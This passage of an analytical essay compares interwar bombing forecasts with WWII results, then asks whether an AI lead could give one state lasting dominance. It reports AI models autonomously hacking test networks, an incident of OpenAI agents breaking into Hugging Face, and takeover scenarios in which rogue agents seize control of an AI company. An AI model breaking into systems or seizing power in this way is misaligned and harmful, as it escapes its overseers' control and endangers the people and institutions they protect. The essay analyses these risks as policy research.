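| Railway wagons loaded, per week | 900,000 (August) | 700,000 (late October) | 550,000 |
| Steel, including occupied countries, tons a month | 2,570,000 (July) | No figure | 1,000,000 |
| Tanks and similar vehicles, per month | 1,616 (August) | 1,612 (October) | 1,854 |

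By December 1944, weapons production was a poor guide to what the German army could do. Germany built more tanks that month than in any other month of the war, but its army attacked in the Ardennes without enough fuel, counting on capturing Allied stocks. Many armoured units stopped when they ran out of fuel.

The attacks on Leuna, the largest synthetic oil plant, show how much effort the oil campaign took. American bombers stopped production there on 12 May 1944, and several thousand workers had part of the plant running again in about ten days. After a second raid on 28 May, it was back at 75% of capacity by early July. Bombers shut it down again on 7 July and 20 July, and each time it restarted within three days. Further raids kept it closed from the end of July until mid-October. In all, the Allies attacked Leuna 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, and it averaged 9% of capacity from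 the first raid to the end of the war. The bearing plants, by contrast, had recovered because the bombers stayed away.

The oil raids also had the kind of effects that the Air Corps Tactical School had predicted. The bombed plants also supplied most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser. Nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000, and munitions makers began to fill shells partly with rock salt. The largest synthetic rubber plant lost production because it depended on hydrogen from Leuna.

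Even more of the economy depended on transport. The German railways ran on coal and delivered it to almost all its other users. By February 1945 the Allies had almost completely cut off the Ruhr, which supplied much of that coal. On 15 March Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

So the industrial web theory was partly right. A modern economy did have a few points on which much else depended, but the Allies had trouble identifying them, and repairs forced them to hit the same points repeatedly. Allied planners did not target the power system, partly because they thought Germany could make up for damage by switching power between regions. The American survey found that German officials had privately feared such an attack, and that destroying 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40% of generating capacity. But the survey had the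 benefit of hindsight, and bearing plants had looked just as promising before the Allies bombed them.

### German civilians: dejected, but at work

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing killed at least 305,000 people in Germany, wounded 780,000 and made about 7.5 million homeless. Since 1.36 million tons of bombs fell inside Germany, there were about 0.8 casualties per ton, compared with the 50 that British planners had expected for London. Many of the bombs fell on fields, and Germany had built strong shelters for about eight million people.

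The survey's interviewers questioned a cross-section of people in western and southern Germany and found that bombing had lowered morale a good deal. People feared the night raids most, stopped believing in victory and lost faith in their leaders. The survey concluded that they would have voted to end the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. But they lived in a police state, which arrested one in every thousand Germans for a political offence in 1944. Absence from work increased and productivity fell somewhat late in the war, yet most people kept working as long as they had the means.

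Douhet's mistake was to treat low morale and political surrender as nearly the same thing. Some of his critics are also wrong to argue that bombing strengthened the will to resist. The survey found little sign of that, and people who had been bombed were more likely to want to give up than people who had not. Meilinger adds that 91% of Germans interviewed named the bombing as the hardest thing they had endured. He also cites absence rates of 20% to 25% in many important factories, a larger effect than the survey's general summary suggests.

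The German leadership came close to alarm once, after the RAF burned much of Hamburg in three nights in July and August 1943 and killed around 40,000 people. Speer told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The RAF could not produce that series, because the firestorm needed conditions that it could rarely repeat. Later raids destroyed other cities without causing the same shock. The Hamburg raids also had an unexpected benefit for German industry. George Ball, another director of the American survey, found that people whose workplaces in central Hamburg had burned down moved to jobs in war plants.

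### What would have happened without the bombing

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey nevertheless called Allied air power "decisive in the war in Western Europe". It credited air power with helping to defeat the submarines, making the invasion of France possible and bringing the German economy close to collapse. The survey judged that even without an invasion of Germany itself, the German armies would have had to stop effective fighting within a few months.

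This is a much weaker claim than the interwar forecast. It covers fighters, patrol aircraft and the planes that supported armies as well as bombers, and it treats bombing as one part of a plan that depended on invasion. It also concerns the sixth year of the war, whereas the forecast was that bombers would end a war in weeks. Meilinger calculates that 72% of the bombs dropped on Germany fell after 1 July 1944, when Allied armies were already in France. He sees this as a reason to think that heavier bombing could have worked earlier, but the Allies did not yet have the bombers or the control of the air to deliver it.

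Advancing armies and bombing also reduced Germany's steel and oil supplies at the same time. Lost territory accounted for about 490,000 tons of the fall in monthly steel production, or nearly a third. Soviet troops took Romania's oilfields in August 1944. Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of bombing from those of losing territory.

Meilinger, a retired US Air Force colonel who wrote to answer critics of air power, objects to judging the campaign by the rise in German output. He points out that the German army also grew, from 120 divisions in 1939 to 318 in 1944, and nobody concludes that fighting it was useless. He prefers to compare production with German plans. In January 1945 Speer reported that Germany had made 35% fewer tanks, 31% fewer aircraft and 42% fewer lorries in 1944 than planned.

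Those figures imply that Germany had planned to build nearly 58,000 aircraft in 1944. Ministries often set targets that they cannot meet, and shortages of labour and materials would have prevented some of this production even without bombing. The gap therefore probably overstates how much production bombing prevented. It could understate it if the planners had already allowed for some bomb damage, but Speer's report doesn't show whether they had.

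The better argument for the bombing is that it made Germany divert resources to defence and repair. In Meilinger's account, anti-aircraft guns used 20% of the ammunition Germany produced, and air defence took a third of its optical equipment and more than half of its radar and signals equipment. About a million people made or operated air defences, and another 3.5 million repaired factories, moved them underground or replaced civilian goods. Together they made up about a fifth of the workforce.

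Even a raid that missed its targets could help the Allied armies by keeping guns and fighters in Germany. How much it helped depends on what else Germany could have done with the resources it used for air defence. Meilinger writes that the aluminium in anti-aircraft shells would have been enough for another 40,000 aircraft. By late 1944, though, Germany could not fuel or crew the aircraft it already had.

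The Allies also used resources to cause this diversion. According to the American survey, Britain put 40% to 50% of its war production into its air forces and the United States put in 35%. Meilinger counts only bombers and gets much smaller shares, 7% of the war effort for Bomber Command and 5% of American arms spending. His figures better measure the resources bombing required, since the Allies would have needed fighters and transport aircraft anyway, but they leave out the escorts that made the later raids possible.

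### Fire raids and blockade in Japan

Japan was much easier to burn than Germany, and it had weaker defences. American B-29 bombers began regular raids from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. They flew at about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target area. On the night of 9 March 1945 they instead attacked Tokyo with incendiaries from about 7,000 feet. The raid burned 15 square miles of the city and caused about 185,000 casualties, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's estimate.

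This raid did more damage than the interwar forecasters' own conversion factors predicted. The table compares casualty rates, leaving out the atomic bombs.

| | Tons of bombs | Casualties | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| British forecast for London | – | – | 50 |
| Germany, whole war | 1,360,000 | 1,085,000 | 0.8 |
| Japan, whole campaign | 160,800 | About 610,000 | 3.8 |
| Tokyo, 9 March 1945 | 1,667 | 185,000 | 111 |

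Forecasting the rest of the campaign from the Tokyo raid would have repeated the Home Office's mistake of extrapolating from Barcelona. Two days after Tokyo, a raid of similar size burned only two square miles of Nagoya. An attack lasting less than an hour destroyed 47% of Yokohama but killed fewer than 5,000 people. By then many Japanese had left the cities or knew when to run.

Douhet's estimate of physical damage seems more accurate for Japan than for Germany. He had allowed about 100 tons of bombs for each square kilometre. In the ten days from 9 March, American bombers used 9,373 tons to burn 31 square miles of Japan's four main cities, or about 117 tons per square kilometre. Because fire spreads, the bombs did not all have to land accurately. But Douhet also thought that 300 tons could end a war, and Japan fought on for five months after the Americans dropped more than five times that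 amount on Tokyo in one night.

By the end of the war the raids had destroyed about 40% of the built-up area of 66 cities, and some 8.5 million people had left for the countryside. The proportion of Japanese who thought Japan could not win rose from 2% in June 1944 to 19% in March 1945 and 68% just before the surrender. As in Germany, this loss of confidence had little direct effect on policy. According to the survey, most Japanese would have "passively faced death" if the Emperor had ordered them to continue.

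Meanwhile, a sea blockade was cutting off the economy's supply of materials. Japan imported nearly all its oil and all the bauxite for its aluminium, and American submarines and aircraft had sunk most of its merchant ships. War production began to fall in November 1944, before the heavy bombing started. The survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut production by 40% to 50% by August 1945. Many of the refineries that bombers destroyed had no oil left to refine, and the survey described much of the economy as being "destroyed twice over".

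A sample of factories in 39 cities allows a rough comparison of the two. In July 1945 undamaged plants were producing 54% of their peak output, and all plants together 35%. If the undamaged plants show the effect of shortages, the blockade and other strains, those strains removed 46 points of output and bomb damage another 19. This probably understates the effect of bombing, because raids also kept workers at home and interrupted supplies to undamaged plants. Meilinger, however, puts production at 94% of its peak in cities that escaped bombing. That figure would make bombing the main cause of the decline, but it is hard to reconcile with the collapse of imports everywhere.

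### Why Japan surrendered

In Tokyo the decision belonged to a council of six senior ministers and officers, whose advice the Emperor normally approved. In May 1945 they began to discuss how to end the war, hoping that the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would mediate. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August. On 9 August the Soviet Union entered the war against Japan, which ended the hope of mediation, and the United States dropped a second atomic bomb, on Nagasaki.

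The United States Strategic Bombing Survey reports that the council was split three to three over the Allied terms both before and after these events. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring the Emperor into the discussion, and the Emperor chose to surrender. Japan still had about two million troops and more than 9,000 aircraft at home.

The bomb therefore seems to have changed no votes on the council, but it helped break the deadlock. Hisatsune Sakomizu, the cabinet secretary, said afterwards that the bomb had been "a good excuse", because nobody had to blame the army or the manufacturers for the defeat. The Soviet attack came within the same three days, so we can't tell from the timing which shock mattered more.

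In the survey's opinion, Japan would certainly have surrendered by 31 December 1945, and in all probability by 1 November, even if the United States had not dropped the atomic bombs, the Soviet Union had not entered the war and no invasion had been planned. The survey assumed that conventional raids would continue, and the Americans planned to increase them from 42,700 tons in July to 115,000 tons a month.

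There are good reasons to doubt such a definite date. Members of the survey had already told the government in June 1945 that bombing and blockade could force Japan to surrender without an invasion, so they were assessing their own prediction. They collected most of their evidence in Japan in about ten weeks. Much of it came from interviews with defeated leaders, who were talking to the victors and had reasons to blame American technology instead of their own decisions. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed these interviews in the 1990s and concluded that they did not support the survey's confidence.

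Meilinger argues that nobody in authority in Japan was seriously considering surrender in late July. Intercepted messages showed that Japanese leaders hoped for an invasion, because they expected it to inflict such heavy losses that the Allies would offer better terms. This is compatible with the council's talks since May, which aimed at a negotiated peace. Three of the six members still rejected the Allied terms after two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war. We cannot be certain that they would have accepted them by Christmas if none of these events had happened, although hunger and the planned bombing would have made holding out much harder.

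### Whether the atomic bomb proved the forecasters right

The survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to do what one aircraft did to Hiroshima. That is close to the destructive power interwar writers had imagined, and Japan surrendered nine days after the attack. Some of those writers could fairly say they had understood where air war was heading.

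But the atomic bomb relied on nuclear fission, which physicists discovered only in 1938, and interwar forecasters had based their calculations on explosives, gas and incendiaries. Governments that planned for a knock-out blow in 1939 were still wrong about what bombers could do then. Japan was also a poor test of the rest of the forecast, because it had lost its navy and its imports and could hardly defend its airspace. The attacks therefore didn't show whether atomic bombers could get past a strong defence or defeat a country at full strength.

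Even the atomic bombing of Hiroshima did not quite produce the collapse that the theory predicted. Trains ran through the city again within 48 hours. The large factories on its edge, which accounted for 74% of its industrial output, were almost undamaged, and the American survey estimated that they could have resumed near-normal production within a month. Of the survivors it interviewed in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, 29% said the bomb had convinced them that Japan could not win.

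The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought that the atomic bomb had changed the problem. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), he recalled a day in August 1944 when British defences shot down 97 of the 101 flying bombs approaching England. That was a triumph against ordinary explosives, but it would have been a catastrophe if the four that got through had been atomic bombs. Britain's defences had worked by inflicting losses too heavy for an attacker to keep raiding, and an attacker with atomic bombs might not need to keep raiding. If a defence has a 90% chance of stopping each aircraft and ten attack, the chance that at least one gets through is 65%. Brodie concluded that armed forces should now exist mainly to prevent wars. In *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), he accepted that the Second World War had not borne out Douhet's ideas, but argued that nuclear weapons had made them relevant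 again.

The British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had served on Tizard's air defence committee, used the survey's figures to argue the reverse. *Letter on Blackett's Book*, Torrey's letter to *Physics Today*, sets out Blackett's calculation. The Allies dropped 1.3 million tons of bombs on Germany without a decisive result. Blackett thought that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do the same material damage, each equal to 3,250 tons of conventional bombs. Because the Soviet Union was much larger than Germany, he concluded that defeating it would take thousands of atomic bombs.

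Torrey, a journalist who had helped write part of the American survey, disputed both steps. The survey had called air power decisive, and it showed that a few types of target had mattered far more than the rest. He also doubted that the number of bombs must grow with a country's size, writing that an elephant is much bigger than a mouse but has only one brain and one heart. He preferred the approach of William Laurence, a *New York Times* reporter who had counted 40 large Soviet cities, added ten bombs for the biggest cities and the oilfields, and arrived at 50.

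Blackett's total is indeed hard to use as a conversion factor, because he treated all tons of bombs as roughly equal. Most of the 1.3 million tons fell in the last ten months of the war, when German production did collapse, and many of the bombs missed. But Torrey chose some of his examples badly. He cited the concentration of bearing production at Schweinfurt, where the survey had found that bombing had no measurable effect on the war. He also assumed that American planners would know which Soviet targets mattered, although they had misjudged Germany's power stations despite having much better information. Laurence treated the destruction of cities as equal to victory.

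Nuclear weapons soon became so numerous and powerful that much of this dispute was out of date. By 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 of them, and it had tested hydrogen bombs hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Even by Blackett's calculations, the destruction that Douhet had described in 1921 was now possible.

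## Could a lead in AI give one side lasting dominance?

If a country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals could threaten nuclear retaliation. They could also try to copy or steal its software, or wreck the computers that run it, before the lead became too large.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2014 that a decisive strategic advantage would be enough for "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition under which a country could win a war with better AI and still lack such an advantage if others caught up ten years later.

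Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on the speed of takeoff, because rival projects are rarely more than a few years apart. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leading project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects may go through it at the same time.

A lead of months could still matter in a takeoff that lasts years. Suppose the leader's software takes three months to double in ability for the first time, and a rival follows the same path six months later. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be than the rival's under the takeoff model.

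| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Each doubling 7% quicker than the last | Every doubling takes three months | Each doubling 7% slower than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 24 | 13 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 36 | 180 | 4 | 2.2 |

The gap widens if progress accelerates and narrows if it slows. But nobody knows how much military power a given gain in efficiency provides, so software that is 180 times as efficient might win a war or make little difference to one.

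*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that a lead in AI could give a country. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents with weapons such as new drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure, but it would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A country with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear retaliation. Its AI might have found the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, confused the enemy's commanders with elaborate deceptions, or designed a missile defence that could stop a retaliatory strike.

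They add that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so the decisive weapon may be one that nobody has thought of yet. This makes the argument hard to refute, because an engineer can show that one proposed weapon would fail but not that every possible weapon would. It is also hard to test, whereas Douhet gave numbers of bombs and square metres that people could compare with the results.

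### What Katzke and Futerman think must be true

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage:

- Military ability must leap forward so quickly that rivals can neither keep up nor intervene.
- The new ability must prevent a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate.

Without arguing that these conditions will hold, they point out that anyone who urges the United States to race for superintelligence has to assume it, and that the race is extremely dangerous if the assumption is right. If superintelligence would disarm China or Russia, those countries would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded, perhaps with a limited strike on data centres or chip factories.

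In their view, a country could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. But the argument for racing depends on governments understanding the stakes, and a project of this size would be very hard to hide. If rivals think they can win, the race is close and the country that started it may lose.

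Rivals might also know about the project but doubt that it will work. Patell and Guest think foreign governments may be unsure whether AI can give a decisive advantage, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether it would use one against them. A government with all these doubts might wait too long. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, list the feasibility of a decisive advantage among five main uncertainties that should shape American strategy.

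### Dominance after a slower takeoff

Katzke and Futerman think gradual progress would let other states keep up. Some people who expect a slower takeoff disagree, because technology could still advance much faster than it does now. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade "seems likely". At that rate, a three-year lead would equal thirty years of ordinary progress, the time between the wire-and-twine aircraft of 1914 and the Mustangs that escorted bombers over Germany in 1944.

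To keep such a lead, the leader would have to stop its discoveries from spreading while still learning from everyone else's. A company that refuses to sell what it invents earns less and can buy fewer chips, and in a fast-growing economy its early investors would soon have little money compared with its competitors. It could avoid some of this by selling access to its AI without releasing the software. A government could fund a secret project more easily, because it can tax the whole economy. Slow dominance is therefore more plausible for a large state than for a company acting alone.

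A country could also pull ahead through economic growth. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn capital into labour, so that national power would depend increasingly on how many AI chips a country has. If one economy grew by 30% a year and another by 10%, the ratio of their sizes would double about every four years. But a larger economy does not eliminate a rival's nuclear weapons. The American economy is already more than ten times as large as Russia's at market exchange rates, and the United States still has to take Russia's arsenal seriously.

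### Copying and theft

Stealing software can close a gap that a rival could never close through its own research. In the accelerating case in the table, the leader is 180 times ahead after 36 months. If the rival then steals a month-old copy, the leader is only about three times ahead. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think that, for this reason, espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived.

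A side that stole the leader's software would still need enough chips to run it and people who knew how to use it. During a very fast takeoff, the copy might be out of date before those people had learned. Stealing software also would not provide the factories, drones or missile defences that the leader had built in the meantime. Theft is therefore most useful early on, before the leader has used its better software to build such equipment.

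This gives the leader a reason to guard its software closely, and Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to do so. But they also want rival powers to be able to see into each other's data centres, because they think secrecy would make a surprise attack more likely.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival that seems about to gain a strategic monopoly. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state might secretly degrade a rival's training runs or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. They think this threat already restrains the leading powers, because AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt. To keep this deterrence stable, they recommend that governments agree on clear steps of escalation and build data centres far from cities.

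The threat has to be both effective and believable, which is difficult. Covert sabotage that ruins a few weeks of training is a believable threat, but a rival would have to keep repeating it to cancel a six-month lead. The Allies had to bomb the Leuna oil plant 22 times because its workers kept repairing it. Destroying the data centres would delay the leader for much longer, but that threat is less believable because it would mean openly attacking a nuclear power.

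The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* suggest that governments often hold back from preventive attacks. Bertrand Russell proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries developed nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive war over AI would be, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely.

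A rival must also notice the danger in time to sabotage the project. Accelerating and slowing projects look similar for the first few doublings, so a government that waited for proof might act only after the leader could defend itself, while acting sooner might mean attacking a project that was never going to succeed.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower the risk by promising convincingly not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival. They acknowledge that a penalty for breaking the promise might seem large today but mean little to a country that had become far more powerful, and that the leaders who made the promise might change their minds or lose office. Government restraint may also not be enough, because foreign governments may fear the country's companies. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers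 treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

### AI in cyberattack and defence

Cyberattack is the quickest way to turn better software into power over other countries, because it needs no new factories. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace and nine that defenders do. Attackers choose the target and the moment, and they need only one success. Defenders build the network the attacker has to cross, can monitor it, and can restore what they lose. Lohn considered how AI might affect each argument and found no single answer to whether it would help attackers or defenders more.

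Evidence from late 2026 shows both attackers and defenders moving faster. In September, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. But Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, while nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that as of early November the developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a month.

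Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses were new. Repairs protect only the people who install them, and attackers were using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, mainly in organisations that had neglected basic precautions.

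The most striking result in attackers' favour comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its earlier simulation of an attack on a company network, *The Last Ones*, has 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI then built a harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two later OpenAI models did so in every completed run, without human help.

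Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all twelve attempts. The quickest success took a little over five hours and about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The result therefore shows that the model can do this reliably, which is a large advance in eight months.

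The AISI test does not show how the model would do against people trying to stop it. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. American bomber crews similarly did much better on practice ranges than they later did over Germany. However, many real companies have weaker security than Zero Energy and nobody monitoring their networks at night.

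Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's earlier simulation, and active defenders have a 5% chance of catching the intruder at each step. Only about 19% of attempts would succeed. But while an air force that lost a bomber also lost its crew, an attacker who loses access to a network may have lost only $50 and could try again. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 88%.

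Fighter pilots could defend Britain by shooting down German aircraft at a rate Germany could not sustain, but defenders of a computer network cannot wear down an attacker this way. If they notice an attempt, they can learn from it and close the route it used, which should make later attempts harder.

The most secure systems still seem to be beyond the models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports tests on real software and hardware in which the model had a 39% success rate on challenges Irregular classes as hard and no successes on those it classes as elite. Disabling a whole country would also require far more than breaking into one company. Lohn notes that cyberattacks played only a limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Even if an attacker cut off a country's power and transport, its success would still depend on the country's leaders deciding to give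 in, and the forecasts about bombing were most wrong about that decision.

### A warning about cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. The companies do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, but both moved up their own switch to the newer standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

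This is close to the best case for defenders. The people who found the weaknesses wanted to get rid of them, and a replacement already existed because others had spent years preparing for a different threat. The RAF was similarly lucky to have a system for directing its fighters before radar arrived. If the newer standards had shared the weaknesses, an early warning would have been much less useful.

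The two separate discoveries are also some evidence against a long monopoly. The companies have not published exact dates, but both say they made their discoveries in "recent months". They add that laboratories outside America are also doing research, so others might find the same weaknesses.

However, a discoverer that wanted to exploit the weaknesses could have kept quiet, which would have given it an advantage that its rivals had no reason to prepare for. Even after a warning, replacement takes time, and two technology companies can change their systems much faster than every bank, hospital and ministry can.

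### Experiments and factories

New physical weapons require testing and production, and better thinking may not speed these up much. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who has to choose which ideas to test. With probability β the researcher picks the best available idea, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the ideas are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is:

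β + (1 − β) × r

If one idea in a hundred is useful, a researcher with β = 0.9 finds a useful one about 8.3 times as fast as a researcher with β = 0.1. If half the ideas are useful, the first researcher is only 1.7 times as fast. Their speeds can never differ by more than a factor of 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times faster, as in software.

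The limit of 9 follows partly from how Luuk defines intelligence. In the model, a cleverer researcher can choose better tests but cannot make a test shorter. Some AI systems already make tests shorter. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites a weather model that its developers report is 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation. If simulations could replace most physical tests of a new weapon, Luuk's limit would matter much less. Simulations probably cannot replace every physical test, since a simulation is only reliable where somebody has checked it against the real world.

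Production is harder to avoid. A leader with a brilliant design for a missile interceptor would still need thousands of interceptors, along with the mines, chip factories and launch sites to support them. Rivals could see much of this work from satellites. AI could eventually run the factories and build more of them, but that would give other countries time to respond.

### Whether submarines and missiles would survive

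A nuclear power can deter a war without being able to win it, as long as the attacker believes that a few of its weapons would survive. Patell and Guest doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, because the attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. The table shows how reliable a first strike would have to be if each attack on a hidden submarine or missile launcher succeeded or failed independently.

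| Hidden submarines and launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 1% |

A single submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so even a 10% chance of missing one would be a terrible risk. A missile defence would reduce that risk, but if five missiles survived and the defence had a 95% chance of stopping each, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one got through and destroyed a city.

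The attacks might not be independent, though. If AI made it possible to track one submarine, the same method might work on every submarine of that type, and a cyberattack on the system that transmits launch orders could disable the whole force at once. The attacker would then need only one method to work, but could have only one chance to find out whether it did, because nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real enemy. Leaders would have to risk their cities on a system that no one had used in war.

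The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Generous and colleagues, who work at or with the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, are less confident. They point out that the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up research, an enemy might find new weaknesses faster than the navy can rebuild its submarines.

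They suggest that a country should prepare many different ways to retaliate, so that no single discovery could disable them all. The United States has already developed several that it chose not to deploy. They acknowledge that this could set off an arms race. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government might be quicker to use its missiles in a crisis if it believed, even wrongly, that they were vulnerable.

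### AI systems that take power themselves

All these arguments assume that superintelligent AI would obey its owners. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the state that built it. A decisive advantage also requires a very rapid leap, which would leave the least time to make sure the system was under control. If it were not, Rendall and colleagues argue, the AI itself might end up dominating everyone.

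Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, doubts that AI could seize power by military force. Steckler argues that an AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten armed forces into standing down. The United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment, and thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the whole internet and the power grid.

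Steckler also expects armed forces to be slow to hand control to AI. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler writes that any one obstacle could be overcome, but that a takeover would require overcoming all of them, and that the delays would give people time to become more alert to the danger.

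The scenario Steckler disputes comes from Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind METR's analysis of pretraining loss. Cotra wrote it after investigating the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the scenario, rogue agents gradually gain control of an AI company and of the development of later systems. By then, governments and armed forces may depend fully on those systems. This answers part of Steckler's objection, because helicopters being offline today does not matter if the takeover comes after armies have reorganised around AI.

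The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much control armed forces would give up, and how soon. Steckler's examples come mainly from peacetime, and war can change an army much faster. The country that still had mounted cavalry in the early 1940s was sending large fleets of escorted bombers over Germany by 1944. If one power gave AI control of its weapons and began to win because of it, others would be under great pressure to do the same.

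Steckler is right that each of the three routes has many obstacles, but the routes are alternatives, and an AI would need only one combination of them to work. Some abilities would also help with more than one route. An AI that was very good at persuasion could recruit people to build weapons and talk officers out of fighting.

Slow military change would also limit a government that wanted to turn its lead in AI into power. Old, disconnected equipment may protect a country from rogue software, but Generous and colleagues regard slow military renewal as a weakness against a rival with new weapons. Both can be true, because a helicopter that hackers can't reach may still be useless against a new kind of drone.

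### Whether AI would help attackers adapt faster than defenders

Believers in the knock-out blow assumed that bombers would improve while defences stayed much the same. It would be a similar mistake to assume that somebody will always find an answer to AI because Britain found one to bombers. Britain had more than five years between the Daventry test and the Battle of Britain. It also had engineers, factories and a scientific base comparable to Germany's. A country without superintelligence might have neither that much time nor researchers comparable to its rival's.

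A leader with an AI monopoly could design a weapon, work out how its rivals would respond and prepare for that response before they had seen the weapon. The history of bombing contains nothing like this. Each side's advantage in the air was brief because the other side's scientists and factories were never far behind.

But AI will not speed up every stage equally. Imagine a defence project like Britain's radar chain, with two years of design and three years of construction. If AI makes design ten times as fast and leaves construction unchanged, the project takes 3.2 years instead of five. An attacker who has to build missiles or drones faces the same limit, so even a large lead in design saves either side only part of the time.

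Software is different because an attacker can use a new cyberattack as soon as it works. If defenders can repair the weakness with software, their own AI may help them do so almost as quickly. A monopoly would be most dangerous when defenders have to replace equipment or persuade thousands of organisations to install a repair, because the attacker may then have months or years to exploit the weakness.

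The most relevant precedent for a monopoly is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. American leaders did not use those four years to impose lasting control on the Soviet Union, and Soviet spies helped end the monopoly sooner. People who expect AI to give one side a decisive advantage can fairly reply that the United States had few bombs at first, and that superintelligence could do much more than one kind of weapon, including helping its owner find spies and prevent a rival from catching up.

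Several of the countries now behind in AI already have nuclear weapons, a protection the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. They do not need to match every new weapon the leader invents, as long as some of their missiles would survive an attack and still receive orders. A nuclear power that fears falling behind in AI could therefore start by checking how much of its deterrent depends on software an enemy might reach.

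## Who made the forecasts and what they stood to gain

The officers who told British ministers that bombers would decide the next war belonged to a new service whose independence depended on ministers believing them. Many of the people who now forecast decisive AI capabilities work for the companies building them.

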